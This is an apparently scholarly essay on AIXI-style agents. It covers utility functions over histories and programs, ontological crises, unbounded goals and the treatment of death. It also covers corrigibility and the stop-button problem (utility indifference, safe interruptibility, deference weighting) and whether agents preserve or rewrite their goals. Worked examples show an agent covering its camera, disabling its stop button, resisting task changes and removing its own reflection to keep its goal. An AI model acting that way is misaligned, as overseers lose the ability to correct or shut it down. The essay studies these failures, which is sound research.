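Hibbard's agent scores a single model, while AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. The simplest way to give AIXI a utility function is to define the function on histories alone, without reference to the programs. The LessWrong post *universal agents and utility functions*, by Anja, replaces the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation with a function that gives a value to every possible history.

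Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that this function still depends only on what the agent sees and does. It could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalties. Mennen's alternative relies on the fact that a program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. It moves the score inside the sum over programs:

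aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_oₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘ Σ_q U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

As in AIXI's equation, q ranges over the programs that produce the given percepts. Suppose q simulates a warehouse where stacking the shelves and covering the camera both lead to a view of full shelves. A utility function over observations must give both actions the same score, but U can give 1 for stacking and 0 for covering because the simulated shelves differ.

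Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading, and that U only has to compute everything that happens and how desirable it is. This is right if someone can supply a suitable U. But for a goal about shelves, U would have to identify the shelves in every program that might turn out to fit the agent's observations.

### The same goal in different models

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that need to share only the format of their inputs and outputs. One might simulate atoms, while another stores pictures and contains nothing that corresponds to an object such as a shelf. If the two give the same percepts for every sequence of actions, no evidence can change the odds between them.

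Suppose the atom program has 1,000 bits and the picture program has 990, so the picture program has 1,024 times the weight. If U is 0 in the picture program whatever the agent does, because that program contains no shelves, the program has no effect on which action is best. But suppose U wrongly counts a stored picture as a shelf, and covering the camera therefore scores 0.001 higher than stacking in the picture program. This small error outweighs an advantage of 1 for stacking in the atom program.

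*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the same difficulty for an agent that replaces one model with another. An agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to percepts, whose format never changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and reward is only a proxy for them.

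His tentative solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's states. A computer searches for two translations, one in each direction, that make the models' predictions about the effects of actions and about sensor readings match as closely as possible. Each new state then gets the utility of the old states it translates into.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the search was as follows.

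| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. If the designer had instead wanted the agent to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would send it to the fourth of the five. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right end" but not if they meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, so the method can't determine from the stated goal which one to keep.

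De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, takes too long for large ones, and requires the agent's sensors and motors to stay the same. AIXI would need its utility function translated for infinitely many programs, many of which resemble nothing a designer had in mind.

The true world may also be missing from the mixture, for example when it contains another AIXI. U then scores only programs that approximate the true world. Those programs gain weight by predicting percepts well, which doesn't guarantee that they represent the shelves correctly.

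### Goals that have no best plan

Wyeth and Hutter return to utility functions over histories and give them a general treatment. In their version of AIXI, a utility function u assigns a nonnegative number to every history, finite or infinite. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected u under AIXI's usual mixture. Environments no longer need to produce rewards. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which u is the discounted sum of rewards.

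The function u also has to be continuous. This means that as any infinite history unfolds, the range of utilities still possible narrows to a single value. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first acts in cycle t. Acting in cycle 2 gives 0.5, and acting in cycle 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more cycle before acting always gives more utility, but an agent that waits forever gets none. However long it has waited, it could still end up with 0 or almost 1, so the range never narrows to a single value.

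Mennen had used the same example in 2012 to show that an agent that always prefers the action with the higher attainable utility would wait forever. Besides a continuity condition, he proposed that the agent choose a policy within some small margin of the best attainable utility and then keep to it. With a margin of 0.01, the agent could commit to acting in cycle 101. Discounting also works. If the payment loses 2 per cent of its value with each cycle of delay, the best time to act is cycle 8.

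Continuity excludes some ordinary-sounding goals. Suppose u is 1 if the shelves are never empty and 0 otherwise. A single empty day, however late, changes the utility from 1 to 0, so u is not continuous. This goal still has a best policy, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for one to exist. The designer could make the utility continuous by giving each later day less weight, but then the agent would accept empty shelves in the distant future for a small gain today.

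### Goals without an upper limit

A designer might also want the agent to store as many boxes as possible, with no maximum. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that a universal agent can't compare policies under such a goal.

The expected utility is a sum over hypotheses of probability times utility. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, every term is 1 and the sum is infinite. This is unavoidable when the hypotheses are programs, because a short program can describe an enormous number. A program for "ten to the power of a billion" is only slightly longer than one for "ten to the power of a thousand". De Blanc shows that the utility is large enough to make the term at least 1 for infinitely many hypotheses.

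Under the hypotheses in his proof, the agent gets the utility whatever it does, so these hypotheses contribute to the expected utility of every policy. That expected utility is therefore infinite or undefined for every policy, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Learning doesn't help, because any history that leaves the utility unbounded is consistent with some hypotheses of this kind.

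The theorem applies to utility functions over percepts where, for any given number, some finite sequence of percepts guarantees a utility above it. De Blanc considers the restriction to percepts philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that a person cares only about perceiving family and friends, not about the people themselves.

Mennen avoids the problem by assuming that utilities are bounded. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition implies the same bound when there are finitely many actions and percepts. If u had no upper limit, it would still have none after some first cycle, then after some second cycle following that one, and so on. These cycles would form an infinite history along which the range of possible utilities never narrowed, which continuity forbids.

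However, bounding the utility function changes the goal. If n boxes are worth n/(n + 1,000), no hypothesis can contribute more to expected utility than its own probability. But the first 1,000 boxes are then worth 0.5, while going from one million to two million adds only about 0.0005. The designer has to choose where utility levels off, and the goal of "as many as possible" doesn't determine that choice.

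### When a program stops producing output

Some probability goes missing when programs stop producing output. Martin and colleagues treat this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance. On this interpretation, the program has failed to make a prediction, and the agent considers every way of dividing the missing probability among possible continuations.

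The choice affects behaviour, as Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment illustrates. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one in two chance that the output stops before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has a weight of 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If the agent always chooses action 2, the reward in cycle t arrives with probability 2^(−t), so the policy is worth

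2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

In these values, the end of output counts as death, with no further reward. An agent that treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst would expect this environment's lowest reward, 1, in every remaining cycle, which adds 2/3 to the value of the risky policy. Another option, which Solomonoff used, is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which removes the danger from the calculation. The last column of the table shows what happens if the designers subtract 3 from both rewards.

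| Treatment of the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | After subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 and −1/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the lowest reward | 1 | 4/3 | −2 and −5/3 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 and −1 |

Only an agent that treats the missing probability as death prefers the safe policy, and it switches to the risky one once the rewards are negative. Unlike in most reinforcement learning, lowering every reward by the same amount changes which policy is best here, because the value of death stays at 0. If the designers also gave death a reward of −3 per cycle, the risky policy would be worth −7/3 and the agent would choose the safe one again.

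Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent won't take an action that brings certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They concede that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, because the way it destroys itself might harm others.

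AIXI's estimate of its chance of death is biased because it only observes its own survival. Each time it takes action 2 in the perilous environment and survives, it doubles the odds it gives to a similar environment without the danger, so after ten survivals they are 1,024 times as high. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated risk from the actions it takes falls to zero, whatever the true risk. It can keep believing that a cliff is deadly only if it never jumps. The value that the designers give to death therefore has less and less influence on risks that the agent takes regularly.

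Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also don't think ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst. Their definition at least makes the designer's choice explicit, because u must assign a value to histories that end.

### How exact the goal can be

For an agent with a finite lifetime, any goal of Mennen's kind can be rewritten as a goal about histories. The utility of a complete history h is

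u(h) = Σ_q w(q | h) · U(q, actions in h),

where w(q | h) is program q's share of the total weight after h. An agent with this u makes the same choices as Mennen's agent. If it covers the camera and then sees full shelves, the history scores badly as long as the most probable programs contain empty shelves and U interprets them correctly. A utility over histories can therefore express a concern for the world.

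Such a function is hard to write. No algorithm can compute the weights exactly, and U must still interpret every program. A designer can state an exact rule about what the agent sees and does, but false observations can satisfy a simple rule of that kind. The designer can state an exact rule about the world if the description of the world can be fixed in advance, as in chess, where everyone agrees on what a board and a checkmate are. A warehouse robot that has to learn its own description of shelves and boxes can have a definite utility function that only approximates what its owner wanted.

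## AIXI with a stop button: does a fixed goal make it obedient?

A designer who has given an agent a goal may later want to stop it, perhaps because the goal turns out to be wrong. Pursuing the goal then conflicts with obeying the designer. For example, an agent earns a reward of 1 per cycle for 100 cycles, but its operator will press a stop button after cycle 50, which ends the rewards. The agent can disable the button, but loses 5 units of reward by doing so. Disabling it gives a total of 95 and accepting the stop gives 50, so an agent that only maximises reward disables the button.

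AIXI would do the same if it considered a press likely enough. If it assigns a press probability p, leaving the button alone has an expected reward of 100 − 50p, so disabling it is better when p is above 10 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an agent that prefers to continue can resist only if it has some action that can affect the interruption. Even with such an action, AIXI would let the operator stop it if disabling the button reduced its reward by 60.

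Some agents lose nothing by stopping. For example, a warehouse robot whose utility depends on full shelves has no reason to resist being stopped if another robot will fill them equally well. AIXI would still lose by stopping in that case, because it maximizes the reward it receives itself.

AIXI may also behave well to avoid being stopped. Suppose the operator presses the button only if the work is careless, and working carefully reduces the agent's lifetime reward by 3. Careful work then gives 97, more than the 95 from disabling the button. If disabling the button reduces the reward by only 2, AIXI disables it and works carelessly.

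### Paying the agent to stop

The designers can compensate the agent for the reward it loses by being stopped. If the compensation is 50, accepting the stop gives 100 and disabling the button still gives 95, so the agent has no incentive to resist. If the compensation is 60, the agent would give up 5 to bring about a press after cycle 50, even if the operator had no plan to press the button, because that gives 105 and working to the end gives 100. When influencing the button in either direction reduces the agent's reward by 5, any compensation between 45 and 55 removes the incentives to prevent a press and to cause one.

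In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward for being stopped is too low, the agent will give up some other reward to make a press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to make a press more likely. An agent rewarded too much for being stopped can be dangerous, because if it can't reach the button, it may do harm to make someone else press it.

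Fixed compensation can also become too small. If the agent finds a way to earn a reward of 2 per cycle, it loses 100 by being stopped halfway, so compensation of 50 is no longer enough. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making an AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

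Soares and colleagues' version adjusts the payment to the agent's expectations. Let U_N be the utility function for the normal goal and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The agent takes an action a, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

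The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if left running. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its total expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. For the stop button, they want a utility function that gives the agent reason to meet five conditions:

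1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't prevent the press.
3. It doesn't cause the press.
4. It creates other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The indifferent agent meets the first condition. Its first action has fixed f(a) by the time it sees the button press, so only U_S affects what it does next. It also won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like an ordinary maximiser that believes nobody ever will.

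Such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose making the software respond to the stop button lowers normal utility by 1, and U_S is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press.

| Software | Normal utility | U_S after a press | Payment f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
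| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent chooses the software that ignores the button. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up 1 unit to repair a broken wire in its button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says one aim of this research is an agent that wants to preserve the switch. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

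The indifferent agent can also break the second and third conditions. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button then stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10 and the agent builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. If there were already an arm that pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it.

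The agent treats building the arm as evidence about the coin, much as evidential decision theory would. Soares and colleagues think that a different way of evaluating hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. They consider the agent's neglect of the button harder to fix, because it results from the compensation itself.

The right compensating reward for AIXI depends on the reward it expects under its mixture of programs, and no algorithm can compute that expectation exactly. In the stop-button example, an error of more than 5 in either direction would bring back an incentive to interfere.

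### Interruptions that don't affect learning

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study a different problem, in which an operator repeatedly interrupts an agent that is still learning. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do more valuable work carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. If the reward is 1 for an uninterrupted trip outside and 0.6 for sorting, the interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended.

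They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. A switch inside the agent imposes another behaviour, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. A policy is safely interruptible if it still learns to act optimally as though no further interruption will come. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any imposed behaviour. The switch may not respond to every press at first, because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from exploring, but its reliability must approach 100 per cent.

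Whether a learning algorithm qualifies depends on how it treats the imposed actions. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. Q-learning updates an estimate using the highest estimated value among the actions available next, whichever action is then taken. Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action actually taken next, even if the operator imposed it.

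In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.9 per step. Another action gives 1, but leads to a place where an interruption can force the agent to take an action with no reward. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the risky plan is worth 2 and the safe one 1.8. If the agent is interrupted at least half the time in that place, the risky plan is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to prefer the risky plan, as the definition of safe interruptibility requires, but Sarsa learns to avoid the place where it can be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, unless it updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed one. The proofs require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

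Orseau and Armstrong's most general result concerns an idealised agent for all deterministic computable environments. They adapt Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in random bursts, by making the bursts more frequent, with a probability of about 1/√t at step t instead of 1/t. They prove that the resulting agent is safely interruptible by the standard of weak asymptotic optimality. Under their interruption schedule, a press of the switch still fails about 14 per cent of the time at step 1,000 and about 7 per cent at step 1,000,000. The original exploration rate would have required a much slower schedule, under which 38 per cent of presses would still fail at step 1,000,000.

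The theorem doesn't cover AIXI, which Orseau and Armstrong call "not a good candidate" because it may not explore enough. But AIXI's equation, like Q-learning, assumes that the agent will choose the best action in every later cycle. If the switch replaces an action and the history records the replacement, AIXI never plans for the next override and so has no reason to prevent it. If the history records AIXI's choice while its motors do something else, the override looks like part of the environment. AIXI can then learn to predict and plan around it, as it can with a stop that cuts off its reward.

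### An agent that sees the button coming

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the policy with the highest reward, given that interruptions will occur, is not safely interruptible in general. In the example with rewards of 0.9 and 1, an agent that knows about the switch stays away because doing so yields 1.8 rather than 1.75. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions from its history, so it could learn to do the same if that history included the imposed actions. Safe interruptibility therefore depends on the agent planning as though the switch didn't exist.

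That assumption is unhelpful when an interruption is scheduled. If an operator stops the robot at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down its box beforehand, but an agent that expects no interruption will start a long job at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong suggest scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution. They also assume the operator has given the agent the correct reward function, but a stop button is most useful when the reward function is wrong.

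The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general result about agents that do consider the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the result and criticises it. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, it prevents the press if it prefers what would happen without one, and causes the press if it prefers what would happen with one. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button. AIXI satisfies this assumption because its preferences depend only on reward.

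*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that, in Thornley's results, the patience that makes an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. If the agent in the first example has 1,000 cycles instead of 100, its gain from disabling the button rises from 45 to 945.

Thorstad objects that arguments for resistance to a stop button need further assumptions about what agents want. An agent might care about human preferences as well as its task. He gives the example of his dog, which drops something it wants to eat when asked. The objection is reasonable against claims about all capable agents, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which cares about requests only for their effect on its reward.

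A designer could give AIXI a utility function that penalises tampering, and in the first example a penalty above 45 would be enough. Soares and colleagues, like Mennen, expect a capable agent to look for gaps in such a penalty. They would rather remove the incentive to tamper than build an agent that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

### Making obedience part of the goal

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a certain class of environments. In these environments, switching off gives a reward of 0 forever, a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one, and some catastrophes bring positive reward. Nayebi extends the result to environments that depend on the whole history, which is AIXI's setting.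 However, the theorem rules out compensation by assumption, because it fixes the reward for switching off at 0, and the proof relies heavily on the tampering action.

Nayebi's alternative is a weighted sum of five utilities, from most to least important: deferring to a human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh deference. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. If the agent waits for approval, its score is at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it acts without approval, its score is at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy is always to wait.

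Nayebi's extension to many rounds is more limited. It meets the fourth condition by requiring every new agent to inherit the same utilities. The proof also needs a safety margin. Larger weights can provide this margin only if each reward counts for less than half as much as the one before, which means that a reward seven cycles ahead counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests restricting the range of rewards. He also shows that deference doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a human might approve a harmful action.

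Another approach makes the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the agent's owner. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0. If the owner knows the plan's value and vetoes it only if it is bad, waiting is worth 0.5, so the agent waits. But if the agent is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good and the owner makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting only 0.94. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference weakens when the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational, and conjectures that agents will usually treat their goals as settled. AIXI treats its final goal as settled because its equation fixes that goal.

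Soares and colleagues add that uncertainty about the goal doesn't make an agent accept every correction. They imagine an agent that learns what satisfies people and concludes that it should drug them. It will accept its programmers' advice about which drugs work better but resist if they try to stop the drugging, because it still follows the rule they gave it for interpreting evidence. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that relying on uncertainty also requires an agent that already tries to serve a human's utility function, and it proposes a construction meant to work for any goal.

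Thornley has proposed an agent with incomplete preferences, which has no preference between shorter and longer lives and so wouldn't give anything up to exchange one for the other. AIXI's preferences can't be incomplete in this way, because it ranks all plans by a single number. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends giving the agent the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped control it would switch itself off instead of harming people. Goldstein argues that the danger of the agent manipulating people into shutting it down isn't so serious. AIXI with only negative rewards is a crude version of this agent, since an end to its rewards is better than anything else it can get.

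### Which kind of loyalty AIXI has

An operator who controls the reward can move AIXI from one task to another without its cooperation. But if AIXI predicts the change, it may try to prevent it. Suppose it has 50 cycles left and expects a reward of 0.8 per cycle from the new task instead of 1 from the old one. The change would reduce its expected total reward by 10, so it would give up 5 units of reward to keep the old task.

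AIXI therefore always pursues the goal in its equation, but it obeys its operator only when obeying brings at least as much reward as the alternatives. An operator can arrange this with extra reward, penalties or a button that is hard to disable, but must update the arrangement as AIXI finds new ways to earn reward. A designer can also include deference in a utility function, as Nayebi does. Such an agent would obey because its goal includes deference, not because its goal is fixed.

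## An agent that can change its own goal

AIXI's actions cannot alter the equation that defines it, so its goal never changes. A physical agent might be able to rewrite its own program, including the part that defines its goal. The debate about Totschnig's idea of full autonomy centers on whether a capable agent would ever choose to change its goal.

The usual argument that an agent wouldn't change its own goal is that it judges every option by its current goal, and a later self with a different goal would probably do less for the current one. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would therefore have a drive to preserve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised this argument and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent.

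### Three ways to score a changed goal

In this model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use from the next cycle on. The agent can install any utility function at any time. Real agents would have less freedom, but if an agent with this much freedom keeps its goal, a more limited agent of the same kind will too.

The three agents differ in how they evaluate the future:

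- A hedonistic agent scores each future cycle with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, even if it changes the function.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that its later self will act on the new one.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips and will make 100 of them if it keeps this goal. If it switches to valuing only stamps, it will make 10 paperclips and 1,000 stamps.

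| Agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent switches because its later self will be pleased with the stamps. It would do even better to install a utility function that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. After the change, the agent has no reason to make anything. They warn that, at worst, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its scores and might be hard to stop.

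The ignorant agent expects 100 clips either way, because it overlooks the effect of the change on its own behaviour. It has no reason to make or avoid the change, so it could lose its goal by accident.

Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally under its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. It can still make harmless changes, such as installing faster code that makes the same choices. Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but the ignorant agent also has such a policy, along with other optimal policies that do modify themselves.

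AIXI plans much like the ignorant agent, because its equation assumes that the same rule will choose every later action. A computer that planned this way might damage or reprogram itself without expecting its later choices to get worse. AIXI keeps its goal because its definition includes no way to lose it, and the equation gives it no reason to protect the goal.

### When a goal gives a reason to abandon it

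Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. A hedonistic agent would use the command, but a realistic agent wouldn't, because its later self would no longer try to win. The realistic agent might still make the chess program report wins that never happened. The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information it receives, so it doesn't remove the incentive to use a delusion box.

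The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect its behaviour, and that the environment does not respond to the change itself. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) describes a case where the environment does respond.

In his example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. The captor orders the maximiser to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, about the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

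The same thing can happen on a small scale. If someone who can inspect the earlier agent's code offers it 95 clips to start valuing stamps, it expects 105 clips from switching and 100 from refusing, so a realistic agent would accept. Such an agent keeps its goal only when doing so serves that goal. Häggström notes that the ultimatum works under both causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer approach that aims partly to make agents resist this kind of blackmail.

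Protecting the goal can also be harmful, because a realistic agent may resist correction by its designers and prevent itself from learning better values. Suppose the designers want the paperclip agent to reflect on its goal tomorrow, and there is an even chance that reflection will make it switch to stamps. The agent then expects 55 clips on average. If it disables the reflection, it will lose 5 clips but can expect 95, so it does. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may similarly remove its own exploration routine, because exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

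### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) applies the realistic agent's test to every change in its own code. *Gödel Machines* describes its initial program, which contains a proof searcher and axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code and utility function. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to that utility function. The AI history overview *2006* (2007) notes that the user can choose any utility function.

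A Gödel machine that values paperclips would rewrite itself to value stamps only if it found a proof that the rewrite leads to more clips. In the first example the rewrite leads to 90 fewer, so the machine will never find such a proof if its axioms are true and consistent. It could find one for a rewrite that gives it a faster method of making clips.

The proof also has to show that making the change now is better than continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would raise output from 100 clips to 120, but the machine can prove that a longer search would find one that raises it to 150, and that the extra searching would reduce output by only 5 clips. The machine should then keep searching. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites that pass this test "globally optimal", because the proof already covers the possible alternatives.

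This optimality is relative to what the machine can prove. A Gödel machine misses any improvement that has no proof, just as AIXItl discards good programs that lack one. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) claims that if there is no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. The claim is reasonable if it means that humans won't find a rewrite with a proof. But people often adopt changes because they worked in tests, and the machine can't do that unless its axioms let it turn the results into a proof.

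Unlike AIXItl, the Gödel machine can replace or even delete its own proof searcher. If it proves that a simple clip-making routine is better than any further search, it can delete everything else, including the statement of its goal. The routine would then serve the original goal without representing it, and could not adapt if the axioms had been wrong about the world.

*Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) presents the Gödel machine as one of several systems built on the principle that only "useful" self-modifications should survive. Any such system needs a standard of usefulness. The Gödel machine uses its original utility function as that standard, so it can change almost everything about itself and still pursue its original goal.

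### AIXI as an existence proof

A different question is which goals a highly capable agent could have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

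AIXI is his main theoretical example. A designer can take any goal whose achievement can be measured and reward the agent for states of the world that satisfy it. AIXI will pursue that reward as well as any agent can. The designer can replace the reward signal without changing anything else, so a supremely capable agent exists for every measurable goal.

The argument requires a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on the content of goals. Armstrong uses the word to mean the ability to achieve goals effectively in general situations, and Legg and Hutter's measure also leaves out their content. Anyone who thinks that intelligence includes choosing worthwhile goals will reject the argument at this step.

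It also assumes that a reward signal can stand in for a goal. But AIXI values the reward itself, which is why it would use a delusion box. Strictly speaking, AIXI combines great capability with a single final goal, maximising reward, and pursuing that goal can lead it to do many different tasks.

The version of AIXI with a utility function is a better existence proof because it can have many different final goals. The proof is still incomplete for goals about paperclips or people, because these are hard to define for every hypothesis. Armstrong mentions this problem in a footnote and sets it aside.

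His claim that AIXI is the most successful reward maximiser "up to a finite constant" is also too strong, because AIXI is the best agent only by the standard of its own prior.

AIXI can't exist in the physical world, so Armstrong adds a second step. He imagines an AIXI-like agent with goal G trying to design a physically possible agent to pursue G. If it can succeed, then an agent with goal G is physically possible, even though its designer isn't. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must accept very strong claims. One is that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive would fail to build an efficient agent with goal G. Another is that such a society couldn't pursue G effectively itself.

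These consequences make the denial look implausible for most goals, but they are not independent evidence. Armstrong says they mainly illustrate how strong a claim it is that no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist. He concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

Even a complete existence proof would not show how common each combination of intelligence and goals is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that few combinations are impossible from the claim that they are all about equally likely. AIXI supports only the first claim, which can be true without the second, just as a bag can contain marbles of every colour and still be 99 per cent red. According to the post, Armstrong means the first claim, but readers will naturally take him to mean the second.

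The proof also doesn't cover how an agent changes over time. Armstrong's thesis is about which agents are possible, and he explicitly doesn't try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely as an agent develops. AIXI is one kind of agent that can learn without limit and keep its goal, but other kinds might not be able to.

### Totschnig's case for a changing goal

Totschnig calls the view that a rational agent never changes its final goal "the finality argument". He notes that it leads to both the fear that an AI with the goal of making paperclips might turn the whole universe into paperclips and the hope that an AI with the goal of helping humanity would be a "steadfastly loyal servant". He argues that both expectations are unfounded.

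He begins with two objections to the finality argument, both of which he considers inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest goals, for example by giving up a political cause to devote themselves to their family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution has given people a jumble of competing motives, so they never had a final goal. The second is that an intelligent agent should be able to recognise when its goal has become absurd. Defenders reply that this projects human standards onto machines.

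Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world, partly because the goal's meaning depends on that understanding. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, an AI that makes paperclips could use up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. If the AI decides that an object shaped like a paperclip would then no longer be a paperclip, it has a reason to stop before using them all up.

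Totschnig argues that a more technical definition wouldn't solve the problem, because every term relies on other terms and on scientific theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If someone today received an instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off, they would have to decide whether to follow what the people who wrote it meant or what those people would have meant if they had known modern chemistry. Totschnig concludes that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI would interpret its instructions, and that for practical purposes it would be deciding its own goal.

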